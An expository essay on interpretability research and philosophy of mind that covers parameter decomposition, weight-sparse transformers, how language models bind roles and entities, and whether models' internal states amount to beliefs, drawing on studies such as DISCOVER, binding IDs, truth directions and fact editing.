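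Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach at Apollo Research in 2025 and tested it on toy networks, including the toy model of superposition. According to Apollo, it largely recovered the known mechanisms but needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms together.

In May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a new version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

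$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. About 10,000 pieces were in use across the model, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token position. When the researchers allowed up to four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed about the same. Dictionaries, by contrast, tend to split their features when they grow. The method also works on attention layers, where many pieces turned out to span several heads.

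During training, a second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. The researchers then run the model with weights

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1,$$

and require its output to stay nearly the same. A piece with an importance of 0 can be fully present, absent or anything between. Some of the values $m_c$ are random, and an optimiser chooses others to do as much damage as possible.

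The way a circuit is tested makes a large difference to its size. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six pieces raises that to 0.895. These pieces form two paths, one carrying forward the information that "princess" is female and the other predicting a pronoun after "lost". By the usual measure, their faithfulness would be excellent. But when an optimiser partly restored some of the supposedly irrelevant pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit chosen to withstand such tampering had 150 pieces, and tampering could still lower the probability to 0.443.

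Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier work on circuits probably underestimates how many components matter. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents six pieces as the whole computation, but it doesn't make the two paths wrong, since they also appear in the larger circuit. More tampering isn't always a better test, because an optimiser can exploit random interference that never arises in normal use. The researchers haven't settled how much tampering a circuit should withstand.

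The decomposition is also far from exact. When the unimportant pieces are randomly ablated, the model predicts text about as well as it did 27% of the way through its training, and stronger optimisers than those used in training can still wreck its output. A practical attraction is that researchers can edit a piece directly. Bushnaq and colleagues made the model turn emoticons into surprised faces by changing what one piece writes, though ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects.

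### Training a model with few connections

Another way to get readable weights is to train a model in which most weights are zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The nodes of their circuits are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream, and each edge is a single nonzero weight.

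The researchers designed 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each task while all other nodes were fixed at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. Removing them from the network severely damaged performance on the tasks.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Someone could draw every connection on a sheet of paper, as McClelland and Rumelhart did with part of their network.

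Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for one open bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they may use a similar method.

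These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. In more complex tasks, some nodes still serve several functions. The researchers have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the "quote type" signal in a sparse model changed which quotation mark the ordinary model predicted, but this work is preliminary.

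*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether each weight can be explained individually. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be, but this is not true of ordinary models, where one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. Similarly, nobody could have read either memory from a single connection in the small network that stored the smells of a rose and a steak.

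## Binding: how a model represents who did what to whom

A list of active features is not enough to distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because both sentences contain the same three words. In the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, and a sum does not depend on order:

$$e(\text{cats}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{dogs}) = e(\text{dogs}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{cats}).$$

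The binding problem is how a network keeps track of which item goes with which position or property. Thorpe's compositional code had this problem with two coloured shapes. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that it also arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and in logic, where "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P". Language models handle these differences well, so their activations must contain more than a set of concepts.

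A network could have separate features for cats as subject and cats as object. It would then need a feature for every combination of a word and a position, and it might have the feature for cats as subject without the one for cats as object. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based their 1988 case against connectionism on this possibility.

### The systematicity argument

Their argument has five premises:

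1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A symbolic theory does explain it. The thought that John loves Mary contains symbols for John, Mary and loving in a definite arrangement, and mental operations respond to that arrangement. A mind that can form this thought has everything it needs to form the other one.
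4. Connectionism does not explain it. Units in a network affect one another only through causal connections, and nothing requires the pattern for "John loves Mary" to contain a part for John. A network could therefore represent one sentence and not the other.
5. A network whose patterns did have such parts would merely implement a symbolic system. Psychologists could then ignore the network, much as a programmer can ignore a computer's transistors.

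Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism either leaves systematicity unexplained or describes only the hardware that symbols run on. They made the same argument about inference. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone who can infer A from "A and B" can do so whatever A and B are about.

Correct behaviour alone does not answer this argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A mind could store them as a list and never make a mistake, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than only three.

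Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that the symbolic explanation has a weak point too. A symbolic mind whose grammar allowed only *a* to come first would lack *bRa*. They reply that such a restriction is an extra complication that needs a special reason, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on which systems are simplest, and a connectionist could also appeal to simplicity.

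### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky accepted that connectionists had to explain systematicity, but he denied that a network with reusable parts would be a mere implementation of a symbolic system. His tensor product representation assigns a vector to each item in a structure (a "filler") and to each position (a "role"). The network binds a filler $f$ to a role $r$ by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives the matrix $f r^\top$. It then adds up the matrices for all the filler-role pairs.

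Let the vector for cats be $c = (1, 2)$ and the one for dogs be $d = (3, 1)$. Let the subject role be $s = (1, 1)$ and the object role $o = (1, -1)$. The verb is the same in both sentences, so it can be left out. "Cats chase dogs" is then

$$c\,s^\top + d\,o^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},$$

while "dogs chase cats" is

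$$d\,s^\top + c\,o^\top = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand column is the sum of the two nouns, $(4, 3)$ in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the sentences. The right-hand column is cats minus dogs in the first sentence and dogs minus cats in the second.

To find the subject, the network multiplies the matrix by a vector that gives 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here that vector is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$:

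$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1/2\\1/2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = c.$$

The subject is cats. Applying the same step to the other matrix gives $(3, 1)$, which is dogs. This "unbinding" is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent. Giving the verb its own role would therefore take a third dimension. With only two, unbinding one role would also bring in parts of the words bound to the others, as Smolensky described.

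A network that works this way can build both sentences from the same four vectors, which is the kind of explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for. But Smolensky designed the scheme himself, and he thought the learning methods and simulators of 1990 were too weak to show whether a network would learn it.

### Fitting the equation to trained networks

Smolensky is also one of the four authors of the August 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues, which tests whether trained networks arrive at tensor products without anyone designing them in. Their procedure, called DISCOVER, starts with a guess about the roles, such as that each letter's role is its position in a list. The researchers then fit a vector for every filler, a vector for every role, a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$, so that

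$$\hat E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

comes as close as possible to the network's own encoding of each input. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the multiplication described above. The matrix $W$ allows for the possibility that the network stores the same structure in rotated or stretched coordinates.

The main test is substitution. The researchers discard the network's encoding, pass $\hat E$ to the rest of the network, and count how often the output is still exactly right. There is no guarantee that this will work. If roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the encodings must satisfy

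$$\hat E(\text{QMZ}) - \hat E(\text{QS}) + \hat E(\text{VS}) = \hat E(\text{VMZ}),$$

and most ways of turning lists into vectors do not.

The first experiments used ten small recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the worst of the ten substitutions gave the right output 99.98% of the time. Across four kinds of network and three tasks that depend on order, the lowest average accuracy was 97.3%.

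Other ways of defining a letter's role fitted worse. One used the letter's two neighbours, as Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense model had done. It had 729 roles to fit, compared with 21 for positions, so extra parameters don't explain why positions fitted better. Giving every letter the same role also failed, except with networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, for which the original order is irrelevant.

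Language models have a vector for every token at every layer, so the researchers had to choose one that might encode a whole sentence. They chose the vector at the full stop and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. They tested five layers in each of seven models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 3 27B. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder always reconstructed the sentence correctly, whether it received the model's vector or the equation's.

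For sentences with more varied grammar, the decoder usually reconstructed more than half of them exactly. Roles based on word position fitted much better than grammatical roles, even when the decoder had to analyse the sentence's grammar. The representation at the full stop therefore seems to be closer to a numbered list of words than a record of who did what to whom.

The decoder was also more accurate with the equation's vectors than with the real ones it had been trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues think that the structure is noisier in the model's vectors than in the equation's. This is plausible, but the decoder was trained only to recover the sentence, so some of what is noise for the decoder might be useful to the language model.

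### Replacing the vectors inside GPT-OSS

A separate decoder cannot show what a language model itself uses, so the researchers also substituted the equation's vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b. The model worked on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three grammar tasks, such as turning a sentence into the passive. The researchers replaced the vector of every token in the problem at all 25 layers, leaving only the instructions and worked examples unchanged.

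The best results came from using roles specific to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", and having each token's vector encode both its own word and the earlier words of the problem. The model did almost as well with these vectors as with its own, and the largest gap, in arithmetic, was 2.36%. With its own vectors, the model's accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the other tasks.

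The researchers wrote the program that assigned these roles, so the equation is given the fact that "economists" is the subject, while GPT-OSS has to work this out. McCoy and colleagues say that they are describing the structure of the representation, not how the model produces it.

If the model uses this structure, changing one part of it should have a predictable effect. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers tried to move "polite" to the other noun by replacing a vector $h$ with

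$$h - W(f_{\text{polite}}\otimes r_{\text{object adjective}}) + W(f_{\text{polite}}\otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}}),$$

with the roles adjusted for each token. The model should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". They tested 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Moving an adjective to another noun | 98.0% |
| Swapping two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
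| Moving a relative clause | 95.8% |
| Moving a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Moving a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Average of all 31 types | 90.3% |

When the researchers edited only the word's own vectors, replacing the word with another still worked almost as well, but moving it to a new position worked much less well. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over more tokens than information about individual words.

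To check whether the edits changed only a word's place in the sequence, the researchers used pairs of sentences in which the same change of place has different grammatical effects. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place. This makes it describe the object of the main verb only in the first sentence. If the edits changed only a word's place, the edit for one sentence should work on the other.

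With prepositional phrases, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. With relative clauses, the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time. So GPT-OSS responds to grammatical structure in these tasks, but word order seems to account for part of the effect when the sentences contain relative clauses.

### Pairings the equation has not seen

A good fit does not prove that fillers and roles have separate vectors. If every word and every role has its own dimension, each product $f \otimes r$ has a single nonzero entry, in a different place for every pairing, and $W$ can assign any vector to each pairing. The equation is then a lookup table, in which the entries for cats as subject and cats as object can be unrelated.

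McCoy and colleagues showed that this is a real danger by building two networks whose encodings they knew. One used tensor products, and the other used an unrelated random vector for each pairing of a letter with a position. DISCOVER approximated both well. But when they left some pairings out of the fitting, DISCOVER could predict the encodings of those pairings only for the network with tensor products.

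They therefore repeated their main experiments with some pairings of words and positions left out. For example, the equation might have to predict the vector for "doctor" as a subject from other subjects and from "doctor" in other positions. If an input contains $n$ missing pairings, someone who knew the words but guessed their positions would be right $1/n!$ of the time.

On trial examples with two missing pairings, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy in GPT-OSS was 94% for syllogisms, close to 100% for the Python and grammar tasks, and only 43% for arithmetic. In the final tests, which used different pairings, arithmetic was again the only task where accuracy was not clearly above chance. One possible reason is that a model treats some combinations of digits as units, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with a 6 and a 9 when it adds.

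For the vectors at full stops, the method depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than the equation needs. In three models, when five pairings were missing from the examples, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. Guessing would give less than 1%. Needing the penalty is not a serious weakness, because the penalty makes lookup tables harder to fit but cannot supply the vectors for missing pairings if the model has no consistent way of encoding them.

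A more important limit is that the researchers left these pairings out only when they fitted the equation. The language models' training text probably had words like "doctor" in every position. The experiment shows that a model encodes "doctor as subject" consistently with its other encodings, but not that it would do so if "doctor" had never been a subject in its training text. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that other networks, trained on text where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject, often made mistakes when it was an object.

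### Binding identifiers

Some models bind items by addition. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts which state, for example, that Alice's home is the French capital and Bob's is the Thai one, without naming either city. They proposed that a model adds the same abstract label, called a binding ID, to the two items that belong together:

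$$h_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_0, \qquad h_{\text{France}} = g(\text{France}) + b'_0.$$

Bob and Thailand get $b_1$ and $b'_1$. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

They estimated the difference $b'_1 - b'_0$ in LLaMA 30B from 500 samples, then used it to swap the two countries' labels. This should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the people's labels as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

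The labels also work across tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, the researchers replaced the labels with ones from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for the original task's labels and 33% for guessing. Every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they studied used binding IDs, but they found a question-answering task that relies on a different mechanism.

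Later work connects the labels with the order of items in the text. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes a subspace that encodes this order and affects which items the model treats as bound. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of nine models and ten tasks, found that position is a reliable guide near the beginning and end of a list but not in the middle. The models also use a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word it is paired with, and a reflexive one, which uses a pointer to the item itself.

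Addition works here because each person and country has its own token, and attention can compare their labels. If the model added all four vectors together, the sum would be the same whether Alice lived in France or in Thailand. Tensor products are useful when a single vector has to hold several pairings, such as the vector at a full stop. DISCOVER cannot always distinguish the two methods, because its equation can also reproduce addition when a vector holds only one pairing.

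The two methods do predict different results for probes. With addition, the difference between "doctor" as the person acting and "doctor" as the person acted on is the same as for any other noun, while with tensor products it depends on the noun. In the example of cats and dogs, the two matrices differ by $(c-d)(s-o)^\top$, so a probe that learned this difference would not help with foxes and hens.

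Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained such probes on one Qwen and two Gemma models, using sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. At the last token of a sentence, probes identified a person's role with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy when tested on the pair of nouns they were trained on. On a new pair, accuracy fell to about 28%, where guessing would give 50%. At the person's own token, probes did slightly better than guessing on new pairs, at 59% to 64%.

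This fits the idea that the representation at the end of a sentence combines its pairings by multiplication, but the evidence is weak. A probe would also fail on new nouns if each pairing had its own unrelated vector, and Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance score to how they set up the probe.

### The residual stream as a memory for variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied how a network learns to bind, which none of the experiments above shows. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, they trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines k=2, j=k and w=j and end with a query for the value of w. Finding the answer could take up to four steps, and other assignments served as distractions.

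For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only to answer with a number. It then began to rely on the number in the first or second line of the program, which raised its accuracy from 12% to 56%. Much later, it learned to follow the assignments, and its accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9%.

Changing the number at the start of a chain and tracking the effects through the network showed how the new method worked. Attention heads copied the number from each assignment to the next until it reached the final question. At each assignment, the residual stream held the variable's name and its value in separate subspaces. Swapping in only the value from another program had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping in only the name did so 87% of the time.

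Wu and colleagues compare this to a computer's memory, in which a name is the address of a value. But the network also kept its old shortcut, and when the answer was in the first line, it often copied the number to the end without following the chain.

### The case that the challenge still stands

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a transformer on 100,000 episodes, each with its own tiny artificial language in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The network received a few examples from a new language and had to interpret longer phrases. They reported that it was about as systematic as people.

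Woydt and colleagues found that the test was easier than it looked, because in 179 of the 200 validation episodes the same combination of operations had already appeared in training with different words. The network still made basic mistakes. In its worst three episodes it was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time, and in one of these it kept confusing "twice" with "thrice". Goodale and Mascarenhas also found that it performed poorly on rules that differed only slightly from those in its training.

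These failures are good evidence against Lake and Baroni's claim, but they come from one small network and are weak evidence about models like GPT-OSS. Goodale and Mascarenhas's other objection applies more widely. They argue that even if the network behaved perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether anything about it explains why it is systematic.

McCoy and colleagues offer more than behavioural evidence. Their edits show that GPT-OSS has parts it can use in different positions, and experiments with binding IDs and variables show the same for other networks. So at least some connectionist networks have reusable parts. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise that nothing about a network *requires* such parts remains true. Early in its training, for example, Wu and colleagues' network could solve a program if the answer was in the first line but fail if the same chain of assignments started further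 down.

Connectionists could reply that training makes reusable parts likely, because they are the simplest way to predict a language in which words occur in many positions. Systematicity would then be the default, as it is in the symbolic account. This would explain why language models are systematic, but not fully why people are, since the models learn from text written by people who were already systematic. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the structure they found may depend on such data.

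### Whether a good approximation means symbols

McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, a view that goes back to Smolensky, which holds that networks approach symbolic systems without exactly becoming them. They do not think that the networks merely implement symbolic systems, and they point out as evidence that their edits to GPT-OSS worked only 90.3% of the time.

This is weak evidence, because the failures could come from errors in the fitted equation or a poor choice of roles, which would make even a perfectly symbolic model fail some of the tests. Better evidence for limitivism would be a case in which the model's departures from the equation help it, for instance by combining grammar with information about what is likely. McCoy and colleagues think such cases probably exist, but they chose tasks that a simple symbolic program could solve, where departures are unlikely to help.

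The approximation supports the claim that GPT-OSS represents some problems in a symbol-like way, at least outside arithmetic. The edits and the missing pairings are stronger evidence for this than the fit, because a lookup table could fit equally well. But a symbolic system also needs operations that respond to structure, which DISCOVER does not examine. Wu and colleagues traced one such operation, but in a small network trained only to follow assignments. It is still an open question whether large language models generally process their representations as symbols.

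## Beliefs and meanings: separate items or one web

A mind that stores thoughts as symbols can keep each belief as a separate item, which it can consult, ignore or lose. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some connectionist networks contain no such separate items. They concluded that if these networks are the right model of human memory, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them do not exist, a view called eliminativism about belief.

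### A network that knows sixteen facts

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. According to Ramsey and colleagues, it makes three assumptions about beliefs, which they called propositional modularity:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.
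- They are semantically interpretable, which means that each has a content, and that the content helps predict what the person will think and do.
- They are causally active, and one belief can produce a conclusion while another that could have produced it stays idle.

An example about Inspector Clouseau illustrates the last assumption. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about whether he drew that inference from one belief, the other, or both.

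Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network to distinguish ten true statements, such as "Dogs have fur", from six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

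Such a network has only 73 weights and biases, and many of them contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues therefore thought it made no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur played a part in a particular judgement. They trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". A symbolic memory would store the extra fact as one extra item, but the two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences stood for the new fact.

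They also claimed that the many possible networks that encode "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. This seems too strong, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already found that versions of NETtalk with completely different weights grouped letters and sounds in nearly the same way. Networks can therefore share a geometry even if no unit or weight matches.

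The argument is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that people are networks of this kind. They also accepted that a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Copernicus corrected Ptolemy's account of the planets without denying that planets existed, whereas chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues thought beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, but admitted that deciding between these two outcomes is a judgement call.

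### Replies from Clark and Egan

Some critics proposed that a belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network processes the corresponding statement. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last longer than these patterns. People can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, but the network has the pattern only while it processes the statement. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but all such dispositions depend on the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is inactive.

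The philosopher Andy Clark argued in *Beyond Eliminativism* (1989) that a good high-level description can group physically different mechanisms. It could then be legitimate to talk about beliefs even if they did not correspond to discrete inner states. He later suggested that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls for help would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur.

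In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich objected that the test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Clouseau drew his conclusion from the belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly rule out the belief about the train as a cause.

Interpretability researchers have the same problem, because ablation is Clark's test applied to part of a network. The backup heads that copy names in GPT-2 Small are one such spare cause. But because the residual stream is a sum, before removing anything researchers can also measure what each head added to it, which gives them evidence about causes that Clark's test leaves out.

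Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, granted that folk psychology treats beliefs as discrete causes, but denied that it implies anything about how they are built. Geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as one thing with a distinct effect, though the chemical structure behind it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. A belief could likewise be a discrete cause in psychology while being spread across a network. *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, by Forster and Saidel, offered a small network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as one in which a single distributed representation can be added or deleted.

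Egan's reply seems right about the existence of beliefs, but it leaves open whether any given network has a separable part for each proposition. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code with such parts would seriously undermine their argument, and left it to their critics to show that one was likely. Stich soon came to suspect that "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false, because nothing determines how wrong a theory can be about something and still refer to it. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's later work, Stich (1994) also complained that philosophers, himself included, kept announcing what ordinary people think about beliefs without doing the empirical work to find out.

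### Concepts, facts and truth in a language model

A dictionary feature comes fairly close to meeting all three conditions. Researchers can turn up one feature by itself, describe what it responds to, and change what the model writes. However, a belief needs a proposition that can be true or false, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature stands only for the bridge. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a more worrying example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

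The word "feature" adds to the confusion because researchers use it both for a state inside the model (the vehicle) and for what that state represents (its content), as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Whether the vehicle is a neuron or a direction is a separate question from whether its content is a concept or a proposition.

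A circuit can involve a proposition even if each of its features stands only for a concept. In the Dallas example, swapping in "California" features showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the capital at least partly through the state, which partly answers Clouseau's question in this case. But the fact that Dallas is in Texas appears in the attribution graph as a connection between two features, and connectionists expected knowledge to be in the connections.

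The clearest example of a state with propositional content comes from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that probes of the network's activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the activations to represent a white piece on e4 instead of a black one, the network's moves suited the altered board. This state is interpretable and causally active, and researchers can change one square at a time. But it lasts only as long as the position, and the researchers had to decide in advance what to look for. Probes that classify pieces as black or white give very different results from probes that classify them by whether they belong to the player whose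 turn it is.

### Truth directions

Other researchers have trained probes on statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" to find a direction that separates what a model treats as true from what it treats as false. Friedman and Duede (2026) review this work in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. An early classifier by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found a more general linear structure in large models, and could intervene on it to make a model treat a true statement as false or the reverse. Bürger and colleagues concluded that there are two directions, a general one ($t_G$) and one that depends on whether the statement is negated ($t_P$).

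A simplified version of their idea shows how the early probe could have failed. Let $\tau$ be $1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and let $p$ be $1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. Suppose that the relevant part of the activation is

$$h = \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where the two directions are perpendicular, with lengths of 1 and 1.2. A difference of means on affirmative statements finds the direction $t_G + t_P$. Reading any statement along it gives

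$$h^\top(t_G + t_P) = \tau\,(1 + 1.44\,p),$$

which is $2.44\,\tau$ for affirmative statements and $-0.44\,\tau$ for negated ones. The probe is perfect on the first kind and wrong about every example of the second. Training on equal numbers of both kinds would cancel $t_P$ and leave the general direction.

Even a perfect truth direction would not be a belief. The same direction applies to all statements, so it could at most mark a proposition as true, and something else would have to specify which proposition. The direction might also track a different property that fits nearly the same labels, such as what experts widely believe.

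### Editing a fact

An edited fact is the best candidate for a lasting belief. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for the tower, so that the model no longer produced "Paris". They then restored the original activations one place at a time. Apart from activations at the last token near the output, certain activations in a middle layer did the most to bring "Paris" back. After the researchers changed the weights in that layer, the model's output placed the tower in Rome and even included advice to fly there to see it.

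The edited fact is interpretable as a proposition and affects more than one answer, but it is fragile. Chalmers notes that the model still does not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", and that such edits seem to apply to "cheese" and "fromage" separately. A successful edit also does not show that the model stored the original fact as a separate item. Ramsey and colleagues' second network acquired only one extra fact, yet it differed from the first throughout.

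Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, suggests the more modest term "tacit knowledge". The philosopher Martin Davies defined this in 1990 as a structure inside a system that causes it to behave in line with a rule that isn't written down anywhere in the system. Davies denied that connectionist networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding argues that language models can, and treats edited facts as preliminary evidence that some do. The term seems to fit an edit that works in only one direction better than "belief" does.

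### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of a model's propositional attitudes, such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 80%. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, because a model that believes there has been an earthquake is very different from one that wants an earthquake. During a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement that a certain queen move would probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

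He distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. A model's representation of the Othello board is therefore a candidate for an occurrent attitude, and its stored location for the Eiffel Tower is a candidate for a dispositional one. This also helps answer the 1990 argument that activation patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs, since an occurrent judgement need not last, but the distinction does not show that the weights hold each standing belief separately.

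A complete log of attitudes is probably impossible, because anyone who believes $p$ is arguably disposed to believe "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$, so the list would never end. Chalmers suggests logging only the occurrent or the most significant attitudes.

Current tools cannot do even that. Causal tracing and ordinary probes test one proposition at a time, so they miss any proposition that nobody thought to test. Researchers have also used them mainly to study beliefs rather than goals or probabilities. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly overcame the first limitation. They used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which were bound together, then combined the results into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This method can find combinations that nobody specified, but only of the types its probes cover. Natural language autoencoders write whole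 sentences without that restriction, but too many of the specific claims in their output are false for it to serve as a log.

Even a good log would not settle whether a model has a mind, because Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes that don't require one. He would count a thermostat's target temperature as a goal of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models' activations represent the world, but consider the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

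### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that researchers who look for beliefs inside a model are working at the wrong level. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman described in 1992. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Belief and acceptance can both guide what the lawyer says, and both have to fit with other things the lawyer takes for granted. The difference appears when circumstances change, because belief responds to evidence and acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on statements labelled true or false would probably not distinguish the two.

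They therefore propose starting from behaviour in many contexts, varying both the evidence and the practical stakes, and using tools that examine the model's internals as part of that work. They suspect that even perfect access to those internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying a model's desires.

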